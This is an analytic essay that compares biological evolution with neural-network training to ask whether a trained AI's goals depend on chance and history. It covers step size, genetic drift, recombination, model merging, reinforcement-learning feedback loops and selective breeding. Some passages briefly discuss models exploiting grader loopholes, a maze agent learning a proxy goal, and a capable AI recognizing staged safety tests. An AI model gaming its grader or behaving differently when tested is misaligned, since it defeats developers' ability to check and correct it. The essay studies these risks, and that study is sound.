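With two factors, the curvature is 2(a + b), which is 2 however the weights divide the total, so there is no reason to expect large steps to disturb the split of 0.8 and 0.2. With three factors, the curvature is 3 if one feature has the whole total and about 2.38 if the two features share it equally. A step size between about 0.67 and 0.84 therefore makes the one-sided solution unstable but leaves the equal split stable.

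Kim and Lee observed this shift in simulated networks with 20-layer pathways. One pathway took the lead at first, as it would have with small steps, but as the curvature rose, the network began to oscillate and part of the signal moved to the other pathway. They saw the same in a small nonlinear network with two three-layer pathways. Their theory concerns linear networks, and even in those, a step size that rebalances the strongest features can leave weaker ones in a single pathway.

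So gradient descent does not always preserve history, and a developer can influence how much it preserves by choosing the step size. An equal split would also make different runs more alike. But in the model with the intended feature and the proxy, an equal split would produce a system that follows each halfway, which is still not what the developers intended.

### Solutions whose parts are useless alone

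A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current weights, so a highly rewarded goal does not affect training unless models slightly closer to it also do better. One commenter in a discussion of reinforcement learning made this point about models that plan towards an internal goal. Such a model might earn a very high reward, but training cannot reach it if models with similar weights do badly.

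Products of factors give an extreme example. If every factor in a product is 0, changing one has no effect, so the gradient is also 0. If the factors start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.01, two factors need about 460 steps to grow to around 1, three need about 10,000, and ten would need about 10^17. Training would therefore never find a solution that required ten such parts if a simpler one were available. Developers choose starting weights and architectures partly to avoid stalls like this.

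Evolution has the same difficulty with combinations, but it can sometimes overcome it. If one mutation is useless or harmful alone but valuable with a second, a lineage carrying the first may gain the second before it dies out. The double mutant can then take over, even though the first mutation never spread by itself. *Stochastic Tunneling of Two Mutations in a Population of Cancer Cells* models this process and finds it more likely when mutation rates are high and the double mutant is very fit. Gradient descent with small steps has no equivalent way to cross a region of higher loss.

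In other cases gradient descent finds coordinated changes that mutation would miss. An argument from alignment research uses a hypothetical network with two identical copies of a module and a check that ruins the output if they differ. A random mutation is very unlikely to change both copies in the same way, so selection would leave them unchanged. Gradient descent can change them together. Suppose the two copies are single weights a and b, both starting at 0, and the loss is (a + b − 2)² + 100(a − b)². Increasing one weight by 0.1 raises the loss from 4 to 4.61. But the gradient is the same for both weights, so they rise together to 1, where the loss is 0.

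Random mutation and gradient descent can each reach some solutions that the other can't, so some outcomes that depended on luck in evolution may be certain or impossible in training.

### Do connecting paths erase history?

One argument against lasting effects of history is that a landscape with millions of dimensions nearly always has a way around an obstacle. In the earlier one-weight model, with loss (w² − 1)², a hump separates the solutions at 1 and −1. If we add a second weight, z, and change the loss to (w² + z² − 1)², the solutions form a circle, and a model can travel around it from w = 1 to w = −1 without the loss ever rising.

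Training does not necessarily follow a path just because one exists. The gradient is 0 everywhere on the circle, so plain gradient descent stops at the point where it reaches the circle. It moves straight towards or away from the centre, so its final position still depends on the model's starting direction from the centre. The extra dimension removes the obstacle, but it also replaces two possible outcomes with infinitely many.

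The same is true of the two features. The solutions that use them all lie on one line, from complete reliance on the proxy to complete reliance on the intended feature, and the training loss doesn't push a model along it. Large steps, however, can move the model towards parts of the line where the surrounding loss is flatter.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step, can also move a model along the line. It favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. If a and b are single weights, the equal split has the smallest sum. If each is the product of two equal weights, every split has the same sum. If each is the product of three equal weights, the sum is smallest when one feature has everything. Weight decay could therefore either weaken or reinforce an early lead.

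New data can provide a more useful push. Suppose the proxy has won, and the developers add examples in which only the intended feature is present. While most examples still contain both, gaining the intended feature or losing the proxy is harmful by itself in the population with large mutations, so the switch requires a double mutant. Gradient descent can lower the proxy's weight while raising the intended feature's. But in the three-factor model, the intended feature's factors are still only about 0.02, and their gradient is proportional to the square of that number. If one example in a thousand is of the new kind, the intended feature would take roughly 1,000 times as long to recover as the proxy took to win.

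## Does it matter that evolution works on interbreeding populations and training on one model?

The difference matters least when mutations are so rare that a population stays nearly uniform genetically and changes almost as a unit. Otherwise, population size, competition between lineages and sex affect how repeatable evolution is. Evolution is less repeatable in small populations, because chance can override selection. Competition and sex usually make it more repeatable, provided that the benefits of different mutations add up. Ordinary training has only loose counterparts to these processes, but developers who choose among several models create a small population.

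### Genetic drift

The biologist Motoo Kimura derived the probability that a variant will eventually spread to the whole population despite drift. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives the formula, which for organisms with one copy of each gene is

probability of fixation = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the variant's advantage and p is its starting share of the population. N is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. It is usually smaller than the headcount. A new mutation has one carrier, so p is 1/N. If the mutation has no effect on fitness, its probability of fixation is also 1/N.

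Suppose a mutation increases fitness by 0.01%. In a population of 1,000, its probability of fixation (spreading to the whole population) is 0.0011, compared with 0.001 for a neutral mutation, so the advantage makes hardly any difference. In a population of a million, its probability of fixation is 0.0002, which is 200 times the 0.000001 for a neutral mutation. A mutation that reduces fitness by 0.01% is only about 10% less likely than a neutral one to reach fixation in the small population, but almost never does so in the large one.

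As a rule of thumb, genetic drift dominates selection when N × s, the population size times the selection coefficient, is well below 1. Outcomes then depend more on chance, because replicate populations accumulate different sets of slightly useful and slightly harmful mutations.

### One mutation at a time

In the earlier example, a population of a million produced a successful mutation with a 1% advantage about once every 5,000 generations. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation, so the mutation needs roughly 2,800 generations to spread from one individual to all but one. More often than not, it does so before the next successful mutation appears.

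If mutations are rarer still, and selection is strong enough to overcome drift, the population is nearly always genetically uniform. *Replaying the Tape of Life* explains that a single path across the fitness landscape can then represent the whole population. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* describes this path as a random walk biased towards higher fitness.

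In this regime, a population behaves almost like a single model. Evolution still differs from training in how random its steps are, but population size mainly affects how often those steps occur.

In a population of 100 million with the same mutation rate, by contrast, a mutation capable of spreading would appear every 50 generations and take about 3,700 generations to take over, so about 70 others would start spreading in the meantime.

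### Competing mutations

Without sex, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals cannot be combined in one genome. The two lineages compete, and one has to lose unless it acquires the other's mutation independently. Biologists call this competition clonal interference.

Competition of this kind favours the mutation with the larger effect. Suppose again that two equally common mutations have advantages of 1% and 2%. If they arise one at a time, the stronger one spreads first in two-thirds of replays, so the probability that two replays begin with the same mutation is (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9. In a tiny population, where drift dominates, the probability is 1/2. In a large population, both mutations are present together and the stronger one nearly always wins, so the probability approaches 1. *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes* (2010) applies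 the same measure to a model with three possible first steps and finds that it rises from 1/3 to 1 as the population grows.

Clonal interference therefore lowers contingency, but only up to a point. Szendro, Franke and colleagues, in *Predictability of evolution depends nonmonotonically on population size*, simulated evolution on a fitness landscape that experimenters had measured for eight mutations in a fungus. Predictability did not always increase with population size. *Optimal population size allows maximum predictability of evolution* (2013) explains that it falls again in very large populations because some individuals carry two or more new mutations, and there are many more useful combinations than useful single mutations (eight mutations, for example, make 28 pairs).

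Population size also affects how easily double mutants cross a fitness valley. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) reports a strong effect, in which small and very large populations sometimes cross the valley, while those of intermediate size tend to climb the nearest peak. This makes evolution more repeatable in populations of intermediate size.

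*Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance* tested the effect of mutation supply in real bacteria. The researchers made collections of 100 to 100,000 mutated copies of the TEM-1 resistance gene and exposed the bacteria carrying them to four concentrations of an antibiotic. About a third of the populations died out, mostly those with small collections or high doses. A model in which survival depended on whether the collection happened to include a useful mutation explained this pattern. Among the survivors, the most common mutation was the one with the largest known effect.

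The researchers expected larger collections to give more repeatable results. When they counted only mutations with large known effects, they found the opposite. Genes from the large collections that had several mutations gave higher resistance than genes with one large-effect mutation alone, so rare combinations may have displaced the usual winner in some populations. The experiment covered only one round of selection, so it cannot show whether the populations would have converged later.

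### Lineages that stay apart

A large population can explore several routes at once. Grimmer illustrates this with a fitness landscape shaped like a maze. All the corridors have equal fitness, the walls are lethal, and the exit leads to higher fitness. A single lineage wanders at random and might take almost any amount of time to get out. An enormous population spreads down every corridor, so its first members reach the exit at a practically fixed time. Parallel search therefore lowers contingency if all that matters is whether anyone finds the exit.

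Lineages can also evolve different solutions and coexist, for instance because each does better when it is rare. Populations that stop interbreeding may become separate species, which makes their differences permanent. In the standard explanation, one population acquires mutation A and the other mutation B. Each mutation is harmless in its own population, but hybrids with both are unhealthy.

For two mutations that have no effect on their own, *Mating system and speciation I* gives an average time of 1/(2μ) + 4N generations for one of them to take over a population, where μ is the mutation rate at each gene and N is the population size. If μ is 2.5 in 10 million and N is 10,000, this takes about two million generations, nearly all of them spent waiting for the right mutation. Speciation makes outcomes depend more on chance, because the chance differences between two populations can no longer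 average out.

### What sex adds

Recombination lets good mutations from different lineages combine. If one parent has the mutation worth 1% and the other has the one worth 2%, a quarter of their offspring will inherit both, as long as the two genes are far apart. *Resampling the pool of genotypic possibilities* describes a repeating cycle in which selection favours certain genomes and recombination breaks them up to form new ones, some fitter than any before. The population can thereby collect all its favourable mutations, whichever lineages they arose in. The simulations assumed no epistasis. Under that assumption, recombination lowers contingency because a useful mutation no longer disappears just for having arisen in a weak genome.

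But recombination also breaks up sets of genes that work only together. Suppose that mutations A and B are harmful alone and valuable as a pair, and that one individual has both. A quarter of its offspring with ordinary mates will inherit the pair. In a population of constant size the average individual is a parent of two offspring, since each offspring has two parents, so a pair with no advantage leaves an average of half a copy in the next generation. To spread, it has to more than double its carriers' reproductive success. A set of ten such genes would need an advantage of more than 512-fold. Without sex, any advantage would give the set some chance. (Genes that sit close together on a chromosome separate less often, so they need a smaller advantage.)

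The geneticist Sewall Wright thought that dividing populations into small, isolated groups protected such sets. Grimmer recounts the objection that when members of a successful group migrate, they interbreed with the locals, which breaks up the set again.

Recombination makes outcomes that depend on one lucky combination of genes less likely, so evolution depends less on chance. But it also helps preserve whatever arrangement is already common, so an early accident can become harder to reverse.

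Third, recombination favours genes that work in many combinations. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) proposed this theory, in which breaking up good combinations is an integral part of the process. The table below gives an invented example, in which each number is the relative fitness of one combination of two genes.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
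| A2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.07 |
| A3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.87 |

Without sex, the best combination, A1B1, takes over. If sex reshuffles the genes completely in each generation and all the versions start out equally common, A2 and B2 spread instead, because they do better on average across their partners. The population then ends with a fitness of 1.2 instead of A1B1's 1.3. Simons Foundation's *why sex* (2010) shows the same contrast in the researchers' simulations.

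*The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat, 2020) examines what share of possible genomes a population has to try before selection favours the version of a gene that does better on average across genomes. With 16 genes in two versions each, there are about 66,000 possible genomes. In a simulated population of 2,000, one generation of selection tested 4.3% of them. When one version of a gene was about 1% better than the other on average, it became more common in 58% of trials. In a variant of the simulation without drift, an average advantage of 8% or more raised this to at least 98%.

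So selection can favour the same genes in two populations even when most of the genomes that occur in one never occur in the other. However, the simulations covered only combinations of existing genes, and recombination cannot make the arrival of new mutations more repeatable.

### How much faster is evolution with sex?

The physicist David MacKay estimated that a population can gain information far faster if it reproduces sexually. His model has a genome of G sites, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good sites. Each generation the population doubles, and only the fitter half survives to breed.

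In a random starting population with genomes of G bits, the number of good sites averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The upper half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so a round of selection that keeps the better half adds about 0.4√G good sites. Recombination then produces new variation for the next round. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) quotes MacKay's abstract, which puts the gain at up to roughly one bit per generation with mutation alone and on the order of √G bits with recombination. For a genome of 100 million bits, √G is 10,000.

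Worden calls MacKay's assumption that the sites' effects add up "absurd". A protein's shape is not a sum of contributions from its parts, and a chain of chemical reactions stops if a single enzyme fails. Worden therefore thinks fitness is more like a product. He had earlier derived the limit as log₂(n/2) bits per generation, where n is the number of offspring per pair, so four offspring would allow one bit.

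Multiplicative fitness effects alone don't undermine MacKay's result. If every good site multiplies fitness by the same factor, the individuals with the most good sites still rank highest, and his model uses only that ranking. The objection is stronger for sites that are useless without one another, because recombination separates them. MacKay's figure is best read as what sex could achieve without such epistasis.

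Worden's limit is not general either. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove that the gain per generation is at most

k × N × C

where N is the population size, C measures in bits how much fitness varies between individuals, and k is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. They attribute the stricter limits of earlier work, including Worden's, to models that ignored chance.

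Their definition implies that more information means more repeatable, less contingent evolution. If selection fixes certain sites in the genome, every replay of evolution will have the same letters there, while the remaining sites will probably differ. In their simulations of a trait to which many genes contributed equally, populations without recombination maintained less information for the same variation in fitness.

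Even with recombination, each site may hold very little information. In one simulation, a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining sites maintained 88 bits, or 0.088 bits per site. That corresponds to having the good version of each site about 67% of the time. Individuals from two replays would each have around 670 good sites, but they would match at only about 56% of sites, compared with 50% by chance. *Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics* (2013) finds that this combination of predictable traits and unpredictable genes is a general feature of complex traits.

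### Is mini-batch noise a kind of drift?

Mini-batch noise shrinks as the batch grows, much as drift shrinks as the population grows. However, drift changes how common variants are even when selection favors none of them, whereas mini-batch noise may not change the weights in directions that don't affect the loss. In the earlier model with an intended feature and a proxy, the two features are identical in every training example. Each feature has a single weight, so any batch changes both weights by the same amount. The noise can change how quickly the weights reach a sum of 1, but not the difference between them.

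If a few examples separate the features, the order of the data can matter, because those examples may have more influence early in training than late.

Reinforcement learning can produce something much closer to drift. Suppose two actions both earn a reward of 1, and the model takes the first with probability p. The simplest method makes whichever action the model has just taken more likely. With step size η, the model's preference for the first action, measured in log-odds, rises by η(1 − p) after it takes that action and falls by ηp after it takes the other. The average change is

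p × η(1 − p) − (1 − p) × ηp = 0

but the variance is η²p(1 − p). Under drift, similarly, a variant's share changes by zero on average, with variance p(1 − p)/N. A single run can therefore wander until the model nearly always takes one of two equally good actions. Developers usually subtract the average reward before updating the model, which in this example makes every update zero.

### Averaging gradients instead of mixing genes

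One argument from alignment research is that training combines experience better than evolution does. Evolution can combine the gains of different individuals only through sexual reproduction, which is inefficient. Developers can average the gradients from many episodes and produce one AI that has learned from all of them.

It matters because training can combine useful changes much faster than interbreeding can. If ten individuals each carry a different useful mutation, it takes at least four generations to bring all ten together, because each generation can at most double the number in one genome. Even when two parents carry five each, a child has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of inheriting all ten. In training, ten copies of a model can each play one episode, and a single step then uses all ten gradients.

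Averaging gradients also avoids breaking up sets of parts that work together, because all the gradients are computed at the same weights and the effects of very small changes add up. MacKay's assumption that effects are additive is therefore a good approximation for small gradient steps, though it is unrealistic for whole genomes. Gradients from different episodes can still conflict and partly cancel.

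A critic of the argument replied that developers still cannot instil particular values or tell which ones they have instilled. The two positions are compatible. Averaging over more episodes removes noise, so it should reduce variation between runs, but it does not remove a mismatch present in every episode, as when the cheese is always in the corner of the maze.

Sex also has a counterpart within a single network, called dropout. It switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so each neuron has to work with changing partners. Vasylenko and colleagues write that the theory of good mixers helped to motivate dropout, a key advance behind deep learning's leap in 2012.

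In the model with two single weights, dropout can remove the dependence on the starting point. If each feature is absent half the time, and counts double when present, the average loss becomes

½(a + b − 1)² + ½(a² + b²)

The only minimum is a = b = 1/3. Every run then relies equally on the intended feature and the proxy, so the runs no longer differ, but the mismatch remains.

### Merging models and training populations

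Developers sometimes merge finished models by averaging their parameters. Whether this works depends, as with sexual reproduction, on how the parts combine. Suppose one model relies entirely on the intended feature and another entirely on the proxy, with a and b as the weights on the two features. If each weight is a single parameter, the merged model has a = b = 0.5, and its loss is still zero. If each weight is the product of three equal parameters, averaging makes every parameter 0.5, so each weight is only 0.125. The merged model then produces a quarter of the correct response, although both original models had zero loss.

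Averaging networks that began with different starting weights can also mix unrelated neurons, because neurons that do the same job may be in different positions. Developers therefore usually merge models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, which are more like members of one species than members of two. Merging these models can average out chance effects of fine-tuning, but not anything they inherited from pretraining.

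Evolution strategies use a population at every step. The developer makes many slightly mutated copies of a network, scores each one, and changes the original's parameters by the average of the mutations, weighted by their scores. Because every mutant contributes, the method resembles recombination more than a contest with one winner. Researchers have fine-tuned large language models this way.

Grimmer points out that a spread-out population responds to a blurred version of the fitness landscape, and that many evolution strategies rest on the same mathematics. In the one-weight model with loss (w² − 1)², mutations with standard deviation σ give an average loss of

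w⁴ + (6σ² − 2)w² + a constant

With σ at 0.1, there are still two minima, near 1 and −1. Once σ reaches about 0.58, the hump between them disappears and every run ends at w = 0. This much blurring removes the contingency, but the network at w = 0 has a loss of 1, far worse than either original solution.

Evolution strategies with a limited number of mutants also bring back some drift. A mutant may score well because its weights sum to nearly 1, and the update then also includes any random change in the mutant's balance between the intended feature and the proxy. Ordinary gradient descent would leave out that irrelevant change.

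In population-based training, developers train several models side by side, periodically replace the worst with copies of the best, and alter settings such as the step size. This resembles Wright's isolated groups, except that copying a whole model keeps its working parts together. If five of ten models follow the intended feature, five follow the proxy, and both kinds score equally well, copying will eventually make all ten models descendants of one, which is equally likely to follow either feature. The ten models will then follow the same feature, but a second population might end up following the other.

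### Does choosing among models restore selection?

Developers often train several versions of a model, release the one that does best in tests, and build the next generation from its data, code or weights. This restores selection on a population, but it is the kind of selection that Boudry and Friederich compared to dog breeding.

Such selection can be powerful if the tests reveal goals. Suppose half of all runs produce the intended goal, and a test identifies it perfectly. With ten runs, the chance that at least one produces the intended goal is 99.9%. Developers can't afford to repeat the largest training runs ten times, but they can more easily repeat fine-tuning.

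Tests are rarely perfect, and selecting models with an imperfect test works best when training already produces the goal developers intended fairly often. Suppose every model with the intended goal passes, and so do 10% of the others. If half of the training runs produced the intended goal, about 91% of the models that pass will have it. If only 1% did, about 9% will.

Goals that the tests do not detect are subject to drift, which is strong here because the population of competing models is tiny. By Kimura's formula, a trait that gives one of ten models a 1% advantage over the others has a 10.9% chance of taking over, compared with 10% for a trait that makes no difference. Millions of people may then use the winning model, but its copies are identical, so they do not make the population any larger, and they all have whatever goal the winner acquired by accident.

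## Does a fixed training set remove the contingency that changing environments create?

A fixed training set removes the contingency that changing environments create, because every run uses the same examples and scoring. But only part of modern training uses a fixed set. In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour helps determine what it learns from next, which can turn a small early difference between runs into a large one. Even if the developers never change what they reward, the model may learn a different goal.

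### When the environment changes

A mass extinction can remove lineages for reasons unrelated to how well adapted they were, as in Gould's lottery. Milder changes alter which traits are useful. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, gives the example of England's peppered moths, which were mostly light until factories blackened some cities. Birds then found light moths more easily and dark ones became common, but light moths took over again once pollution fell.

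A temporary change leaves a lasting trace only if something disappears in the meantime. Suppose that each moth inherits its colour from one parent, and that the better-camouflaged colour has a fixed 10% advantage. The ratio of favoured to unfavoured moths then grows by 10% per generation. To go from 1% to 99% of the population, that ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, which takes

ln(99 × 99) / ln(1.1) ≈ 96 generations

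The favoured colour wins from any starting share, unless it is so rare that bad luck eliminates it.

If soot favours dark moths for 96 generations, light moths fall from 99% to 1%. Once the air clears, they recover in another 96 generations, returning the population to where it started. But after 200 generations of soot, a population of a million would contain about 0.5 light moths on average, so the light colour would probably be gone. Its return would then depend on a new mutation or on moths arriving from elsewhere.

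### When fitness depends on what others do

In that example, a moth's advantage does not depend on how many others share its colour. When fitness does depend on how common a type is, biologists call it frequency-dependent. Suppose that animals of types A and B use different mating calls, and can breed only with partners that know the same call. Each type's payoff, in offspring, is then proportional to its own share of the population. If A's share is p, its share in the next generation is

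p′ = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If A starts at 51%, its share rises to 52%, 54%, 58%, 65%, 78%, 93% and then 99%. If it starts at 49%, its share falls just as quickly and A dies out. Nothing in the calculation is random, so the starting share alone decides which type survives. Even if A leaves 10% more offspring than B when the two are equally common, it dies out from any starting share below about 47.6%.

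Frequency dependence can also erase the effect of a population's history. *Phage-induced diversification improves host evolvability* (Williams, 2013) models bacteria living with phages, the viruses that infect them. When infection requires a genetic match between virus and host, the most common strain suffers most and rare strains have the advantage, so many strains coexist. In the two-type example, if each type's payoff equals the other type's share of the population instead of its own, any mixture becomes half A and half B after one generation.

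In other cases, the population never settles on one type. Sotala describes bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote, which lets them kill their competitors. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria with only the antidote take over. Making the antidote then wastes energy too, so bacteria that make neither spread until a new toxin producer can kill them. The type that is common at a given time depends on where the cycle began.

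### When two species adapt to each other

In coevolution, two populations are part of each other's environment. A chance mutation in a population of bacteria changes the conditions for the viruses that infect it (phages), and their response changes which traits help the bacteria next. *Molecular evidence of parallel evolution in a cyanophage* describes an experiment in which bacteria repeatedly evolved resistance and phages repeatedly overcame it, over about 400 bacterial generations. The replicate populations diverged substantially.

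Experiments on phage lambda show how this can happen. Lambda enters *E. coli* through a protein called LamB. The bacteria can evolve to produce less LamB, and the virus can evolve to enter through another protein, OmpF. *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* reports tests of six types of virus that had arisen on the way to using OmpF. Four had a significantly larger advantage over their ancestor on the coevolved bacteria than on the original ones, one had a larger advantage on the original bacteria, and one did about equally well on both. Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022), in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, found that resistant bacteria favour the ability to use OmpF only in viruses that already carry certain mutations. Whether the virus evolves this ability can therefore depend on which species changes first.

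*Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* followed RNA molecules that evolved alongside parasitic RNAs. The host molecules split into branches that shared few mutations. In an earlier experiment without frequent contact with parasites, the hosts had evolved in a single direction, and their evolution soon slowed down. Parasites probably drove the branching, but one experiment can't show whether a repeat would produce the same branches.

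Other arms races are highly repeatable. In *The Molecular and Genetic Basis of Repeatable Coevolution*, replicate populations of *E. coli* and the phage T3 evolved in similar ways. The viruses' changes were more alike than the bacteria's, often occurring at the same position in a gene. This is probably because the bacteria only had to disable an enzyme, which many mutations can do, while the viruses had to gain a specific new way of binding. *More evolvable bacteriophages better suppress their host* describes phage lambda's arms race as predictable under certain conditions, partly because one of the bacterial resistance genes contains a repetitive stretch that mutates unusually often. Coevolution seems to add the most contingency when each side has several good responses that are about equally easy to evolve.

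Human social motives also evolved among others who were adapting at the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares's account of primate history and Millidge's account of competition both rely on this fact. The repeated game from earlier shows how it could make kindness depend on history. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability 0.8, and some players always cheat while others cooperate until their partner cheats. Two cooperators average 15 points each, and two cheaters average 5 each. When a cooperator meets a cheater, the cheater averages 9 points and the cooperator 4. If players meet at random, cooperators do better than cheaters only when they make up more than a seventh of the population. Below that share they die out, even though everyone would score three times as much in a population of cooperators as in a population of cheaters.

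A lone cooperator among strangers would therefore do worse than the cheaters. But early humans did not meet at random, and a rare cooperator does better than the cheaters if more than one in 11 of its encounters is with another cooperator. Relatives who live together could easily meet that condition, which supports Millidge's view that some form of cooperation would evolve repeatedly. The details, such as which offences to forgive and how to recognize an ally, are more likely to vary. They may be more like mating calls, where several different calls would work as long as everyone nearby shares the same one.

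### How fixed is training?

Pretraining comes closest to a fixed environment. Developers assemble the text beforehand, and the model always receives the actual preceding words, even when it predicted different ones, so its errors don't change what it trains on. The pressure on the weights shifts during a run, because examples the model already predicts well have less influence, but the text is the same for every run. Differences in starting weights can still matter, as they did in the three-factor model.

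In reinforcement learning, the model's actions produce its training data. Suppose a maze agent has learned to run to the corner, and the developers then move the cheese in some mazes. The agent can learn from the missing reward that the corner is a bad choice in those mazes. But it has to reach the cheese at least occasionally before a reward can make cheese-seeking more likely. An agent that explores more will collect different evidence from the same mazes.

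Practice can create a stronger loop. Imagine a coding agent that looks for bugs either by reading the program or by running tests. Suppose, for simplicity, that practice makes its success rate with each method equal to the share of the time it uses that method. An agent that runs tests 51% of the time succeeds slightly more often with tests, so training makes it run them more, and it gets better at them. It ends up always running tests, while an agent that starts at 49% ends up always reading. The mating-call example works the same way. In reality, the loop would weaken if the agent became good enough at both methods, and developers can weaken it further with human-written examples or a reward for trying unfamiliar methods.

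One alignment researcher argues that the main source of safety-relevant path dependence will be feedback in which a model's behaviour influences its own training data or supervision. The researcher expects this feedback by default in reinforcement learning, and also in active learning, where a model's current weaknesses determine which examples people label next. Ordinary pretraining lacks this loop, so whether training is highly path dependent would depend on the kind of AI development. The researcher adds that language models could acquire a similar loop when they write out intermediate reasoning that then affects what they do.

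No experiment supports this prediction. The mechanism is plausible, but feedback can shrink differences between runs as well as amplify them, so we cannot conclude from feedback alone that runs will end with different goals.

Self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, can have either effect. A commenter on Sotala's essay gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A tactic might win against weak early versions, then stop working once all the versions have learned to defend against it. But in a two-player game with a winner and a loser, every perfect strategy guarantees the same result, so runs that reached perfect play would be equally strong even if their styles differed. In a coordination game, however, separate runs may learn incompatible strategies. If two copies of a robot controller have to pass each other in a corridor, they can both keep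 left or both keep right. One run may settle on left and another on right, and robots from the two runs would collide.

Developers also revise their graders and environments. When a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, they try to close the loophole, so the loopholes one model happens to find shape the environment of its successors. One guess, suggested by the T3 experiment, is that if there are many ways to fool a grader and only a few ways to do the task properly, models from different runs should differ more in how they cheat than in how well they do the task. But if one loophole is much easier to find than the others, models from most runs will find it.

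New training corpora also contain text written by earlier models. Suppose an accident of training makes one model express an opinion 20 percentage points more often than people do, and each later model expresses it as often as its corpus does. If a tenth of the relevant text comes from the previous model and the rest from people, the excess falls to 2 points in the next model and 0.2 in the one after. If nine-tenths comes from the previous model, the excess falls only to 18 and then about 16 points, and takes about seven generations to halve. The excess fades in both cases unless something amplifies it, such as people preferring to share text that expresses the opinion. Because companies collect much of the same text from the web, an early accident could also make their models more alike and their shared traits more arbitrary.

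### Can a trainer avoid the problem by holding the criterion constant?

Sotala thinks that changing selection pressures weaken the usual argument from human behaviour, which starts from the premise that evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness. In Sotala's account, selection favoured different traits at different times, and fitness measures only how strongly it favoured them. For example, a breeder who prefers light moths might have 100 moths and let all 36 light ones breed, along with 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 dark ones. This would raise the share of the gene version for light colour from 60% to 67.5%. That version would have higher fitness, but only because the breeder selected for colour.

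By contrast, someone training a picture classifier can reward correct classification from start to finish. To the extent that the analogy with evolution holds, Sotala therefore expects AIs to be more likely than humans to do what their training selected for. Humans themselves have kept many of the desires that evolution gave them, including the desire for children. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. (Sotala offers all this as weak evidence and is wary of drawing strong conclusions from analogies.)

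One commenter replied that moth colours did not change at random. Dark moths spread because they survived and reproduced better, and light moths later spread for the same reason, so the criterion was always survival and reproduction. Sotala answered that AlphaGo's rewards always pushed it towards a winning board, while selection on the bacteria first favoured making toxin and then opposed it. Both descriptions are accurate but differ in their level of detail. Evolution's criterion, described broadly, is as constant as winning at Go. Even ordinary training varies when described in enough detail, since each mini-batch favours a slightly different change to the weights.

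A constant criterion also does not guarantee a matching goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their maze agent for reaching the cheese in every episode, but it still learned to run to the corner because the mazes were too uniform. A more varied environment would have helped.

Suppose a moth of fixed colour leaves 1.1 offspring when it matches the trees and 0.9 when it doesn't, while a moth that can change colour to match always leaves 1.05, because changing colour uses energy. If the trees never change, moths of the right fixed colour outcompete the colour-changers. If the trees alternate between light and dark each generation, the fixed-colour population changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 every two generations, while the colour-changing population grows by a factor of 1.05² ≈ 1.10. The changing environment therefore favours the ability to keep matching the trees, which is what matters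 for survival. Similarly, a trainer who wants an agent to seek cheese should keep rewarding it for reaching the cheese while changing the cheese's location.

The same commenter thought the argument for mismatch needs only drives that lead to new actions when circumstances change, not a single, constant criterion. People have feared death and been curious about the world throughout history, but those motives led them to eradicate smallpox only recently. An AI's goals could likewise stay the same while their consequences changed drastically. Sotala accepts this, but rejects the stronger claim that human evolution gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognizable. People of the distant past would have understood the wish to destroy a disease, even if the methods would have baffled them.

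### Is selective breeding a better analogy?

Dog breeding may be a better guide to training than natural selection if the main difference is that somebody chooses the criterion. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argues that people can deliberately shape training, and that breeding suggests a "much more tentative conclusion" about the risks. If people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), he expects the results would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the programme at every stage, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities.

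Dogs give this view some support. According to a later version of the argument, they have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Its proponent acknowledges that the example has limits, since a superintelligent dog might decide that people were mediocre owners and replace them with better ones.

One reply is that deliberate selection has less control than natural selection in one respect, because breeders can select only for what they notice. Darwin wrote, in a passage Boudry and Friederich quote, that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. Pugs and bulldogs have breathing problems even though breeders chose their looks with care. Selection by sight also depends on what the observer can see. A tiger's orange coat works as camouflage because its prey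 are poor at telling orange from green, though it looks bright to most people. Developers who judge a model by its behaviour may have similar blind spots, and the model's goals may be strange in ways that their tests do not reveal.

The critic who gave the tiger example added that breeders start from a familiar animal that varies within narrow limits, while a neural network could turn into almost anything that passes the tests. Another participant objected that the number of possibilities is little help in predicting which one training will produce. Neural networks have an inductive bias towards simple solutions, and developers can specify the desired output for billions of examples, which gives them far finer control than breeders have. The objection is right about the counting argument, but it doesn't show that the simplest solution that fits the examples is the one the developers want.

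Breeding also gives little evidence about what happens when an agent gains much more power, since no breeder has had to predict what a dog would do with the ability to remake the world. Developers cannot easily test how an AI would respond to having that ability, because a capable AI might recognize a staged test and a real one would be too dangerous.

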